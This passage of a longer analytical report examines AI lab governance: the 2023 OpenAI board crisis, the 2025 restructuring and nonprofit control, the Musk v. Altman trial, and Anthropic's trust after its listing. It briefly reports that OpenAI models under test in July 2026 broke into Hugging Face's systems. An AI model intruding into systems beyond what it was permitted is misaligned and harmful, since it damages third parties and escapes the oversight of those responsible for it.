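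Microsoft had committed $13 billion to OpenAI's for-profit business but had no seat on the board. *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) reports that Microsoft's directors received a memo in January 2023 that put the expected return at $92 billion. Microsoft had a licence to sell products based on OpenAI's technology and a right to take part in "major decisions" that affected those sales, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman Day 9* (2026). GeekWire reports that a Microsoft executive acknowledged at the trial that the company had at one stage held effective approval rights over major transactions, though he said it had never refused a request. Microsoft had no say over who ran OpenAI, though it could have blocked a merger if those approval rights applied in November 2023.

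The board was small because several directors had recently left and the rest could not agree on replacements. They had considered several AI safety researchers, including Paul Christiano. Heath (2026), in *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*, recounts Toner's testimony that Altman generally proposed people from commercial start-ups and contributed significantly to the deadlock. The departures also gave Sutskever the board majority he needed to replace Altman. According to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, he had thought about doing so for at least a year, but it was not feasible until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam".

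### The five days

On Thursday, November 16, Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner signed a document that dismissed Altman and made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive (Field, 2026, *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster*). They announced it the next day, and the only reason they gave was that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the board. They also removed Brockman as chairman. They wanted him to stay as president, but he resigned within hours. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified that he had no warning (Courthouse News, *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI 'amateur city' in Musk-Altman feud*).

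By Saturday, Microsoft's lawyers were drawing up papers for a new company that could employ Altman and anyone who followed him. Investors were pressing for his return. One of them, Thrive Capital, had been about to lead a purchase of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. The press reported that Thrive had not yet paid and that Altman's departure put the deal in doubt.

OpenAI's executives told the directors that the company would collapse without Altman, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever recalled that Toner answered, in effect, that a collapse would be consistent with the mission. That weekend the directors also discussed a merger with Anthropic, whose leaders would have run the combined company. Sutskever, who was very unhappy about the idea, testified that Anthropic raised practical obstacles and the talks ended almost at once.

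On Sunday D'Angelo looked for a compromise on board membership, but Altman texted Murati that he and Nadella had told D'Angelo it wouldn't work. Murati was by then trying to bring Altman back. That night the directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, former head of the streaming site Twitch, and said in a statement that they stood by their decision. They again cited, in general terms, Altman's lack of transparency.

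Microsoft announced on Monday that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI lab there. Almost all of OpenAI's employees then signed a letter threatening to join them unless the board reinstated both men and resigned. Fan and Nguyen count nearly 670 signatures from 700 employees, while Field reports more than 750 within days. The workforce was nearer 770, so the second figure is possible. Murati signed first, and Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman, also signed.

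The two sides settled late on Tuesday. Altman returned as chief executive and Brockman as president, but neither got a seat on the board. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former chairman of Twitter, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined him. Microsoft received a non-voting observer seat, which it gave up in July 2024 amid antitrust scrutiny. Employees were able to sell their shares in early 2024.

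### Why the directors acted

In their testimony, the directors focused more on honesty than on the conflict described in early reports, between people who wanted to sell products quickly and people who cared about the mission. Toner told the court that there was "no one single cause" but a pattern involving Altman's candour and his resistance to oversight, according to Fortune (2026). Sutskever had collected examples in a 52-page memo, which he sent to the three independent directors as a disappearing email. He kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to stop the discussions.

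McCauley confirmed in her deposition that at least six incidents had contributed. Altman had allegedly claimed, falsely, that a joint safety board had approved three enhancements to the model GPT-4, and that OpenAI's legal department had said a later version, GPT-4 Turbo, didn't need the safety board's review. He had also failed to tell the directors about the launch of ChatGPT and about a test of GPT-4 in India that went ahead without such a review. He had delayed adding a safety expert to the board of directors, and had allegedly misrepresented McCauley as saying that Toner should leave.

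Four of these incidents involve safety reviews or safety expertise, but WilmerHale found that the decision did not arise from concerns about product safety. Both can be true if the directors did not think any particular model was dangerous but no longer trusted Altman to tell them whether anyone had checked. WilmerHale also concluded that the board's brief public statement had described its reasons accurately, according to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024.

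OpenAI released only that summary, as OODA Loop's *Sam Altman Rejoins OpenAI Board of Directors* (2024) notes, although WilmerHale had interviewed dozens of people and read more than 30,000 documents. Taylor and Summers supervised the work, according to an OpenAI post (2023). McCauley testified that she had doubted Taylor could be impartial, because Altman had earlier proposed him as a director and Taylor had mentioned his many connections to Altman. Sutskever said he knew of no reason to doubt Taylor's or Summers's independence.

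The quality of the directors' evidence is also in dispute. Most or all of the screenshots in the memo came from Murati, and Sutskever did not check her account with the people it concerned. He admitted he never had first-hand knowledge of whether GPT-4 Turbo went through the safety board. He said this had taught him the importance of such knowledge, though he had learned no facts that changed his view. Murati's testimony supports the general charge against Altman. *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (Khaleej Times, 2026) reports that she told the court he would say one thing to one person and the opposite to another. But she described her concerns as purely about management.

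OpenAI's lawyer hinted at another motive. She asked Sutskever about an October 2023 article in which Toner had criticized OpenAI and, as he remembered it, praised Anthropic. Sutskever had discussed Toner's removal with Altman and at one point supported it, so Toner may have had a personal reason to want Altman gone. The merger talks began after the dismissal, and Sutskever did not know which side had proposed them, though Toner's possible motive makes them look suspicious. Field and Lopatto (2026) report in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle* that Toner called the merger an option worth considering among difficult ones. The talks point more to a lack of planning for the weekend than to a secret plan.

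Commercial pressure may have contributed indirectly to the crisis. In September 2022 Murati complained in writing that OpenAI's top goal was to reach $100 million in revenue and that Altman did not care how the company got there. Musk's lawyers argued in a filing that Microsoft had made this figure a condition of its next $10 billion investment. The lawyers had an interest in making this claim, but Murati wrote her complaint well before any lawsuit. If the lawyers are right, some of the management habits that later troubled the directors developed while Altman was trying to satisfy an investor.

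### What a single case can settle

The crisis supports Toner and McCauley's point that legal power over a lab is not enough to restrain it. But a single case cannot show how often a board would lose, and the causes are hard to separate cleanly because the job offer, the share sale and the board's silence all had their effects in the same few days. The best evidence of what would have happened without any one of them is what the participants wrote at the time and later said under oath.

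Firing a popular chief executive is also a much harsher step than ordering three more months of tests. Employees who would resign over Altman's firing might have complained about a late launch but stayed. And if OpenAI's board had privately talked managers out of a risky release in, say, 2021, few outsiders would know.

### The staff and Microsoft could rebuild the lab

On the most pessimistic reading, the board was bound to lose because OpenAI's staff could move to another company. According to The American Bazaar, Nadella testified that Microsoft had finished the legal work on a new subsidiary within 24 hours. He estimated that hiring Altman and much of the staff on matching terms would cost nearly $25 billion, almost twice what Microsoft had committed to OpenAI. That averages more than $32 million for each of 770 employees, though their actual holdings must have been very unequal. Microsoft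 also had chips and a licence to OpenAI's technology, so the staff could have gone back to work quickly.

Employees who own shares are usually reluctant to resign together, because doing so would destroy the shares' value. Microsoft was ready to match OpenAI employees' shares, which would have removed most of that loss. This strengthened the employees' bargaining position, since they could leave and still have almost as much as before.

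Toner testified that the offer "changed the calculus" for the board, because it made the threats to leave more credible and gave Altman more leverage. She has an obvious reason to prefer this explanation to one that blames the directors. But Sutskever also said he changed sides because he thought OpenAI would not survive. Nobody knows how many people would have moved to Microsoft, since Altman's return meant they didn't have to.

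The board's chances would have been much better without Microsoft's offer. Employees starting a new company would have needed money, chips and their own models, and rivals would have hired people a few at a time. The directors could have waited, and some employees would probably have changed their minds. Even if the directors had kept control, the lab might have been badly weakened. Nadella recalled that people were already leaving and talking about a new company before he stepped in, and Murati feared losing researchers to Google DeepMind or to Musk.

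The pending share sale mattered less than Microsoft's offer. It gave employees a price for their shares and a deadline for selling, so they stood to lose cash within weeks. If the sale had been cancelled before the crisis, they would still have held shares whose value depended on OpenAI's survival. Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman even though his own vested shares were worth about $4 billion, judging from texts that Heath quotes. He testified that he had not been worried about losing them, but this was convenient for him to say, and he still had a stake of about $7 billion by his own estimate in May 2026, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026). His vote is more persuasive than his testimony, but one director's choice is weak evidence of how several hundred employees who were expecting to sell would have acted. Without the sale, they might have signed the letter more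 slowly, but most would probably still have signed it with Microsoft's offer open.

### The board had the power and used it badly

Those who think corporate structure can restrain a lab can reply that OpenAI's structure worked as its designers intended. Four directors dismissed Altman, the chief executive, and WilmerHale found that they had acted within their broad discretion. No investor could overrule them. When a lawyer asked Nadella what Microsoft could have done if OpenAI had ignored its suggestions for new directors, he answered, "None." Altman returned only because the directors agreed. On this view, they could have kept him out if they had prepared better.

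There is plenty of evidence that the board prepared badly. WilmerHale found that it had acted on a shortened timetable, without a full inquiry, and without warning key stakeholders or letting Altman respond. Toner confirmed at the trial that neither Altman nor Brockman had a chance to give his side, and that the board had not looked at their personnel files. Sutskever called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience. He had expected the staff not to feel strongly either way.

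The directors had not even secured the support of Murati, whom they chose as interim chief executive. She did not want to stay in the role unless the board could "legitimize" its decision. Toner thought Murati could have done much to legitimize it herself by telling her colleagues that her own complaints had influenced the board. Toner said Murati was waiting to see which side would prevail and did not realize how much her own position would influence the outcome.

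The board explained itself no better to Microsoft. Nadella wanted to know whether there had been fraud, a security problem or something equally serious. He got no clear answer, suspected jealousy or miscommunication, and dismissed the affair as "amateur city". The directors gave him no reason to hesitate before backing Altman, though he might have done so anyway to protect Microsoft's investment.

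The directors had reason to keep their plan secret before the vote. If Sutskever was right about Altman, warning anyone close to him could have ended the attempt. But this does not explain why the directors said so little after the vote, when Altman could no longer stop it.

Publishing the six incidents on the first day would have given sympathetic employees something to defend. It might not have been enough, because the two people who knew the case best still changed sides and signed the letter. Sutskever had written the memo. Murati had supplied most of the evidence for it, and she told Altman on Sunday night that the directors had explained all their reasons to her. Sutskever doubted that OpenAI would survive, but he did not doubt that the charges were true.

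Explaining why it had fired Altman could have saved the board mainly by preventing a panic, before employees came to believe that everyone else was leaving. The directors needed a detailed statement ready on Friday, an interim chief executive willing to endorse it publicly, and a call to Nadella before he started making his own plans. They would then have had a fair chance, though Microsoft could still have offered to hire Altman and OpenAI's employees.

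### What the directors won

The outgoing directors did not concede everything. The staff's letter demanded that the whole board resign, but D'Angelo kept his seat. The letter also named Taylor and the former congressman Will Hurd as suitable new directors, but only Taylor joined. Altman stayed off the board until March 2024. The journalist Ronan Farrow says in *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman’s ‘unconstrained’ relationship with the truth* that the directors who had fired Altman agreed to leave only if there was an inquiry.

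In 2024, OpenAI elected three more directors with experience of running large organizations. Before the crisis, the board had spent months failing to agree on one new independent director. That year OpenAI also tightened its conflict-of-interest policy and set up an anonymous hotline for whistleblowers. Altman gave up control of the OpenAI Startup Fund, a venture fund whose ownership, according to Toner, he had not disclosed to the board.

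The directors could bargain because nobody could remove them. If investors had held the votes, Altman and Microsoft would not have needed to negotiate with four unpopular directors. The need to negotiate is the best evidence from the episode that legal form gave the board real influence.

Microsoft had some influence over the new board too. Nadella objected to two candidates, Diane Greene and Bing Gordon, because of their ties to Google and Amazon, and neither joined. According to GeekWire, he said that Altman and other insiders had asked for his opinion and that the board could have ignored it. Microsoft also suggested 13 or 14 people. None got a seat at first, but one of them, former Gates Foundation head Sue Desmond-Hellmann, joined in March 2024. Microsoft's role looks more like an informal veto over people close to its competitors than like choosing the board, which is how Musk's lawyer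 described it.

The directors won mostly procedural changes. WilmerHale found that Altman's conduct had not required his removal, and the new board declared its full confidence in him. In May 2024 Sutskever left the company, and soon afterwards OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team, which had studied how to control extremely powerful AI. There is no sign that any of the changes made OpenAI give up a profitable launch. The directors would have needed more time to hold out for a safety researcher on the new board or a published report, but Microsoft's offer made each extra day of negotiation more dangerous for them.

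### Whether the board deserved to prevail

Another objection is that the board should not have had so much power. Four directors were able to dismiss the head of one of the world's most important AI companies on evidence they had not fully investigated, and then to discuss handing the company to a competitor. Fried and Reiter see the episode as a case of unaccountable guardians doing harm. Employees wrote that they could not work for people who lacked "competence, judgment and care for our mission and employees".

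Toner's remark about the destruction of the company made this worse, although the remark follows from a mission to benefit humanity. A nonprofit should be willing to lose its business if the business endangers the people the nonprofit exists to serve. Sutskever accepted that this could be true in extreme circumstances, but thought OpenAI was nowhere near them. Nobody outside the board could judge, because the directors had not published their evidence.

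Altman was partly responsible for the board's weakness. In April 2023 he and Brockman had proposed removing D'Angelo over a conflict of interest. Toner thought they were looking for an excuse because D'Angelo had begun to supervise the company more actively. She also testified that Altman had considered donating several hundred thousand dollars to Hurd's campaign while expecting Hurd to return to the board, until she, McCauley and D'Angelo objected. If her account is right, the board lacked independent members partly because Altman had obstructed their appointment.

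Making the directors answerable to investors or staff would have made them more accountable, but it would also have made Altman almost impossible to dismiss. A fairer procedure would have preserved more of their independence. A larger board that employees respected could have hired outside investigators, heard Altman's answer and published its findings with the decision. Employees would have found it harder to call such a board incompetent, and Microsoft would have had a clear answer to its questions. But the board could hardly have kept an inquiry that large secret from Altman. The inquiry might also have led the directors to keep him, since WilmerHale, with far more evidence than they had, did not think they needed to dismiss him.

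## Whether OpenAI's nonprofit kept control after the 2025 restructuring

In 2024, the directors who took over after Altman's return planned to turn OpenAI's business into a public benefit corporation (PBC) that the nonprofit would no longer control. In October 2025, they instead signed agreements that kept the nonprofit in control, at least formally, and gave investors most of the financial terms they had wanted.

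### From the 2024 plan to the October 2025 deal

Nonprofit control had made it hard for OpenAI to raise capital and pay staff in shares, as the Stanford law professor Robert Bartlett explains in Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). Investors who put in $6.6 billion in October 2024 could reportedly ask for their money back if OpenAI did not convert within two years. SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor, led a $40 billion funding round in March 2025 and could cut the total to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year.

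Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review on October 9, 2024, in response to news of the plan. She hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser, and worked with California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. Musk was already suing to stop the change. EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 nonprofit, labor and philanthropic groups, pressed Bonta to intervene.

On May 5, 2025, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) attributes the reversal to "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general. The attorneys general have an interest in taking credit, but OpenAI gave a similar account at the time, citing its talks with both offices and with civic leaders. On May 15, OpenAI (2025) wrote to Bonta's office that many of the legal arguments in a petition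 against its plans would "collapse under a fair account of the facts".

The two offices spent the next few months on the revised plan. Neither objected when OpenAI completed its recapitalization on October 28, exchanging its old ownership interests for new shares.

### What investors gained

The restructuring removed the cap on investors' returns, and Bartlett expected it to clear the way for a public listing. Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until 2030 or until someone verifies that OpenAI has built artificial general intelligence (AGI), whichever comes first. Fortune (2025) reports that Microsoft gave up its position as OpenAI's exclusive cloud supplier, and that OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

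The cap had mattered most if OpenAI became enormously profitable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that investors' capped claims came to $600 billion and the nonprofit owned everything above that. If the business eventually paid out $500 billion, the nonprofit would have received nothing under the cap, but a 26% stake would bring it $130 billion. If the business paid out $10 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $9.4 trillion under the cap, against $2.6 trillion from the stake. In general, if V is the total payout and C the investors' capped claims, the nonprofit did better under the cap when

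V − C > 0.26V, or V > C / 0.74.

With C at $600 billion, the break-even point is about $811 billion. The Foundation's right to more shares if the price rises tenfold would recover some of the difference. Not For Private Gain (2026) describes the cap's removal as a loss, because the cap limited investors' influence if OpenAI became exceptionally powerful, but acknowledges that the stake lets the Foundation start spending sooner. Removing the cap also made delay more expensive for investors, because they now share in every extra dollar a faster launch brings in.

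### What the Foundation kept

The Foundation's power over OpenAI's board comes from Class N stock, which is separate from the 26% stake that gives it a share of the profits. As Orson Aguilar and Catherine Bracy (2026) point out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, the Foundation could sell its whole stake and still control the board. Fortune (2026) therefore confused ownership with control when it reported that the Foundation "ceded 74% control" in the restructuring. Not For Private Gain calculates that the March 2026 funding round may have reduced the stake to 22.3%, which would not have affected the Class N rights.

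The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), an agreement with the nonprofit, states that the Foundation has the "sole" power to appoint the PBC's directors and also the power to remove them. It does not call the removal power "sole", so other shareholders may also be able to remove directors. Even then, only the Foundation could fill the empty seats.

The PBC also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell the company or its main assets, or create most other classes of stock that can vote on directors. It needs the same approval for any charter or bylaw change that would particularly harm the holder of the Class N stock. Ben & Jerry's guardians had weaker protection, and their new parent company forced several of them out by changing the rules on who could serve.

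The memorandum's list does not include borrowing, staff pay or contracts for computing capacity, so OpenAI does not have to ask the Foundation before committing to payments that only rapid growth would cover. The Foundation could replace the directors who approved such a contract, but the company would still owe the money.

On safety and security, the memorandum allows the PBC's directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. This is much stricter than the balancing that ordinary PBC law requires. If researchers asked for three more months before a release to study behaviour they could not explain, the directors would have to ignore the lost sales when deciding.

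The rule has two weak points. Aguilar and Bracy note that the company's charter does not define "safety and security decisions". Managers could present the same three-month delay as a question of product quality or timing, and the directors could then weigh the lost revenue as usual. A director might also sincerely believe that humanity benefits if OpenAI stays ahead of less careful rivals, and vote to launch for the sake of the mission.

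### The conditions set by California and Delaware

The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation, not the PBC. Under the memorandum, the PBC must sign a contract that gives the committee an "effective approval right" over the PBC's actions on safety and security. The committee can halt a release or order other safeguards. Its chair, Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, cannot be a PBC director. He can attend all the PBC's board and committee meetings and receives everything its directors regularly see, along with any other safety information they are given.

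The memorandum gave OpenAI a year to ensure that one more Foundation director served only on the Foundation's board. It requires a majority of the PBC's directors to be independent, but lets the PBC's board decide whether a director's outside interests could compromise their judgment. Directors who sit on both boards must take annual training on their separate duties, and the PBC's compliance officer provides part of that training.

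Bonta's office must receive at least 21 days' notice before the Foundation consents to a change of control, a new mission or a reduction in its Class N rights. The office can hire experts to study the proposal at the Foundation's expense. It can also meet members of one of the Foundation's committees twice a year and senior PBC staff every quarter. The PBC must publish a report on its mission at least once a year.

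These conditions give the attorney general time and information, but no veto. If he objected to a change, he would have to persuade the Foundation to drop it or ask a court to stop it. The Foundation's board decides when, "if ever", to give up the Class N stock. OpenAI cannot end the memorandum without the state's consent, and the San Francisco Superior Court hears disputes about it. Delaware obtained many of the same commitments, including advance notice of significant changes in governance.

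### The first year of the new structure

At the start of September 2026, all of the Foundation's ten directors except Kolter also sat on the PBC's board. In July, OpenAI had added David Vélez of the digital bank Nubank and Robin Vince of the bank BNY to both boards. Both banks are OpenAI customers. According to Not For Private Gain, six of the ten directors have commercial ties to OpenAI or its market.

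On September 9 Paul Christiano joined only the Foundation's board, which met the condition about six weeks early. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment of the first year, grades OpenAI as meeting "the minimum requirements for nonprofit control, but not the intent", because only two of eleven directors serve on that board alone. It dismisses Christiano's appointment as looking like a public relations move. The timing, weeks after a serious safety failure, fits that explanation. But OpenAI could have met the condition with someone far less critical of the company, and Christiano had been one of the candidates the old board could not agree on in 2023.

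The overlap between the two boards makes it awkward for the Foundation to supervise the company. If nine people approve a launch as PBC directors, the same nine would have to overrule themselves as Foundation directors to stop it, and their strongest sanction would be to remove themselves from the PBC's board. But they know much more about the business than the outside directors of 2023 did. The two boards also have the same legal duty on safety questions, so conflicts over safety come more from the directors' habits and outside interests than from the law.

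A director with no OpenAI shares may still profit from OpenAI's growth through outside interests, some of which are large. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chip company Cerebras about two months after the memorandum, when Altman, Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo held personal stakes in Cerebras. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs Sierra, which builds chatbots on OpenAI's models.

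The card's grade for safety is partly unfair. The card criticizes OpenAI for removing safety from its mission and then dismantling its safety teams. OpenAI did drop "safely" from the mission statement in its tax filings, and the scholar Alnoor Ebrahim told Fortune this was a sign that profits now came first. But the directors' legal duty comes from the mission in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, and the memorandum required that mission to stay the same. Not For Private Gain, which also criticizes OpenAI, rates it as compliant on this point. The card's list of four dissolved teams includes Superalignment, which OpenAI disbanded in 2024, before the restructuring.

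OpenAI does not seem to have answered the report card directly. Its fullest account of the Foundation's role came from Taylor, at the trial of Musk's lawsuit in May 2026. Asked whether the nonprofit had its own staff for AI safety research, he said that the PBC "does AI research and ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". The question was about research rather than the committee's powers, but his answer suggests that Taylor, who chairs both boards, does not see the Foundation mainly as the company's supervisor.

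The Foundation's hiring fits his description. It made its first full-time hires in March 2026, to give away money and run its operations. As of September, it had no chief executive and no publicly known staff for overseeing the PBC, so the part-time directors on the committee may have to rely on the company's employees to tell them what to worry about. The Foundation could change this, because the memorandum requires the PBC to supply the staff and services the Foundation reasonably needs, free of charge, and the Foundation's board decides what is needed if the two disagree. There is no sign that the company has refused a request, so the Foundation may be short of staff because its directors have chosen not to ask for more.

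### Whether the committee has stopped anything

Kolter told the court in May 2026 that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said the committee had also delayed models on many other occasions by asking for more information before its final review, and that the company had not pushed back. His testimony is some evidence that the Foundation has imposed its values on the business. The critic Robert Weissman had seen no evidence that it ever had when he called its control "illusory" in October 2025, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025).

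Kolter's testimony is also the best public evidence that OpenAI's structure has restrained the company since 2023. He was under oath and described specific events, but he was vouching for his own committee in a trial where OpenAI had good reason to show that its nonprofit still mattered. He did not identify the models or say how long they were delayed. The committee's powers date from September 2024, so both delays may have come before the restructuring. The lack of resistance could mean that managers accept the committee's authority, or that it asked for only a few days when waiting made little difference to the company.

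In July 2026, OpenAI models that the company was testing broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee had heard of earlier warning signs or had any part in decisions about the tests. The committee's authority covers model development as well as release, so it could probably have demanded better safeguards if someone had told it about the problem. OpenAI said afterwards that the committee would oversee the investigation. In August the company paused some work on its next model, Astra, until it could meet stricter security requirements, but it has not publicly credited the committee with the pause.

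The committee's power to halt a release was of little use against a model that caused harm before its release. To prevent such harm, it would need to know about dangerous experiments while they were under way, which is difficult for part-time directors without their own staff.

### Who can enforce the mission

OpenAI's mission is supposed to benefit all of humanity, but the public must rely on the states to enforce it. Delaware's attorney general represents the nonprofit's beneficiaries, and California's supervises charitable assets held in the state. Large shareholders could sue the PBC's directors, but are unlikely to do so to slow the company down.

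Enforcement therefore depends on two elected officials with many other duties, and critics can only try to persuade them. In May 2026 EyesOnOpenAI asked Bonta to revisit his agreement in light of evidence from the Musk trial, according to the Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026). By July his office had confirmed to the coalition that it was investigating OpenAI.

California Attorney General Bonta sued both the Foundation and the PBC on November 16, 2026, over the July incident and others like it. His claims, unfair competition and public nuisance, do not depend on the nonprofit or the memorandum, and he could bring them against any company. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of answering his subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. If he is right, a year of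 regular access to the company had not given his office a clear view of its safety problems.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit singled the company out for a problem "identified by every major AI lab" (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). He also said OpenAI had engaged constructively with Bonta's office. No court has yet decided who is right.

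### Why Musk lost

Musk, who had co-founded and funded OpenAI, sued to enforce its mission himself, claiming that Altman, Brockman and OpenAI had breached a charitable trust and unjustly enriched themselves. According to Michigan Public (2026), he wanted the court to remove both men and dismantle the for-profit business, and OpenAI and Microsoft could have had to give the nonprofit up to $150 billion. OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy argued that Musk had no charitable trust to enforce because his donations had come without conditions.

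On May 18, 2026, after three weeks of testimony and less than two hours of deliberation, all nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late, so they never decided whether his claims had merit. He had three years to sue, and he argued that the breach was not complete, or that he had not known of it, until Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023. OpenAI replied that he had known enough long before then. The Daily Journal reports that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers had twice refused to end the case early on this ground because Musk's version of events would have put his claims within the limit.

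The verdict was only advisory, but the judge accepted it and dismissed both claims as untimely. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* notes that the jurors also did not decide whether Microsoft had aided a breach. Each side still treated the result as proof of its own account. OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt said the jury had found Musk's stories to be "stories, not facts", and Musk insisted that the only open question was when the defendants had stolen a charity. The jury decided neither point, and it did not consider whether OpenAI had kept the promises it made to the attorneys general in 2025.

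Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about antitrust claims* (Swift, 2026) reports that his lawyers were preparing the appeal in late May and that his antitrust claims could still lead to a second phase of the case. The judge suggested that he would struggle to win, Fortune (2026) reports. An appeal on the time limit would be about what Musk knew and when. If he won the appeal, another court might have to decide whether OpenAI had broken its charitable promises.

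### Two readings of the deal

On one reading, investors got what they wanted. Their returns no longer have a cap, OpenAI can list its shares, and SoftBank had no reason to cut its funding. They gave up little, since investors in sought-after technology companies often accept shares with few or no votes. Most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, and they supervise a business whose success would make the Foundation one of the richest charities in the world.

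The other reading is that charity law protected the nonprofit's control from investor pressure. Senator Chris Coons of Delaware welcomed the agreement because a nonprofit "remains in control of OpenAI" (Office of Senator Chris Coons, *Senator Coons statement on Delaware agreement with OpenAI*, 2025). The history supports him more than critics usually admit. In 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's oversight, with billions of dollars depending on a restructuring, but it changed course after two attorneys general intervened. An ordinary public benefit corporation could have gone ahead with its shareholders' approval.

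The nonprofit's own directors had been ready to give up its control, and legal constraints were needed to stop them. They can propose giving it up again, and a future attorney general might care less. The structure therefore protects the nonprofit's control better against investors than against a Foundation board that agrees with them.

The two readings are compatible. Investors may have accepted the Foundation's control because they doubted it would ever cost them much. The company's value rose from about $500 billion at the restructuring to a reported $1.25 trillion in November 2026, so fear of the Foundation has not kept buyers away. Investors may still have discounted the price for that risk, since rapid growth could explain the rise even with a discount. The evidence so far shows that charity law preserved a real power and that the Foundation has used it at least mildly, but there is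 no public case of the Foundation refusing OpenAI a large profit.

OpenAI could settle part of the question by publishing documents it already has. The contract with the committee would show what "safety and security" covers. The dates and lengths of the two delays, along with any objections from the managers, would show whether the committee had imposed any burden on the company. This information would fit naturally in the PBC's first annual report on its mission, but OpenAI had not published one by early September 2026.

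The listing planned for 2027 will be another test of the Foundation's control. The prospectus should show whether the Class N rights and the committee's contract survive unchanged, and how seriously OpenAI warns investors that the Foundation might put safety ahead of their returns. A harder test would come if the committee blocked a model that managers, staff and investors all wanted to release. If the model stayed unreleased and the committee's members kept their seats, that would be strong evidence that the Foundation's control is real.

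## Whether Anthropic's trust can hold against founders and investors

Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, ahead of OpenAI, and changed its charter to do so. The Long-Term Benefit Trust kept its right to elect most of the board. The seven co-founders gained a majority of the votes on most other shareholder matters, and employees gained votes on a few. Outside investors are now much less able to get rid of the Trust, which was the early worry about it, but founders and staff together may be able to overrule it.

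### Who elects the seven directors

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the preliminary prospectus of October 26, lists five classes of common stock. The public buys Class A, which carries one vote per share. Class N, held mostly by business partners such as Amazon and Google, has the same claim on profits but no vote on general matters. Classes T, F and E carry votes but no claim on profits.

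The Trust owns the only Class T share and uses it to elect and remove four of the seven directors. The share does not expire and carries no vote on other general matters. Zinner, working from the final prospectus, reports that one of the four seats needs an additional approval.

Shareholders elect the other three directors in a general vote. A company owned by the co-founders holds the single Class F share, which carries 50.1% of that vote, so the founders can fill all three seats on their own. Issuing more Class A stock does not dilute this majority. The founders also own about 240 million Class A shares each, according to Lichtenberg, or about 1.68 billion together. Anthropic sold the public 1.127 billion at the listing, so the founders have more ordinary votes than the new investors. Dario Amodei also votes the shares of two charities, Rijo reports.

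A majority of the founders decides how to vote the Class F share. If they cannot agree, its votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. The share lapses once fewer than three founders have remained at the company for 90 days. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, and Lichtenberg notes that a founder could give away 98% and still have a say in the controlling vote.

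A majority of the existing trustees appoints each new trustee, after notifying the board's nominating and governance committee. Trustees serve one-year terms, which they can renew indefinitely. Four of the trust's five seats were occupied when Anthropic filed its final prospectus.

Employees other than the co-founders receive Class E shares, which vote only on certain limited matters, but Mowshowitz concludes from the October prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. Neither group could do it alone, so employees may have the deciding vote in a serious dispute between founders and trustees.

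### What the listing changed

*Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) describes the rules in force a few weeks before the listing. Comparing those rules with the prospectus shows who gained power and who lost it.

| Rule | Before the listing | After the listing |
|---|---|---|
| Trust's seats | Four of seven | Four of seven |
| Other seats | Common shareholders chose two, preferred shareholders one | The general vote decides all three, and the founders have 50.1% of it |
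| Who could overrule the Trust | A large majority of stockholders | Founders and employees together, in Mowshowitz's reading |
| Special vote for employees | None | Class E, on limited matters |

Yasmin Razavi was the investors' director, elected by the preferred shareholders. In earlier versions of the charter, certain decisions needed the approval of either 61% of the directors or the investors' director. The threshold looks carefully chosen, because three directors on a board of five make 60% and four on a board of seven make about 57%. A bare majority elected by the Trust therefore could not have approved those decisions without the support of the investors' director or another director.

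That clause was no longer in the charter by October 2026. The investors' director still had some influence, because if Anthropic issued certain new stock without her approval, such as stock for an employee option plan, it triggered protections against dilution. She probably had other powers under the Investors' Rights Agreement, which Anthropic had not published. Such agreements usually lose most of their force when a company goes public.

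The investor override was harder to find. Under the pre-listing charter, nobody could turn the Trust's share into ordinary stock without the Trust's consent and large majorities of several share classes. From this, loops reasoned that the way to dismantle the Trust had to be in the trust agreement, which was also unpublished. A third unpublished document, the Voting Agreement, might have committed the trustees to choose directors in a particular way. Four days before the October prospectus, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a translated Wall Street Journal article, still described the Trust's terms as undisclosed.

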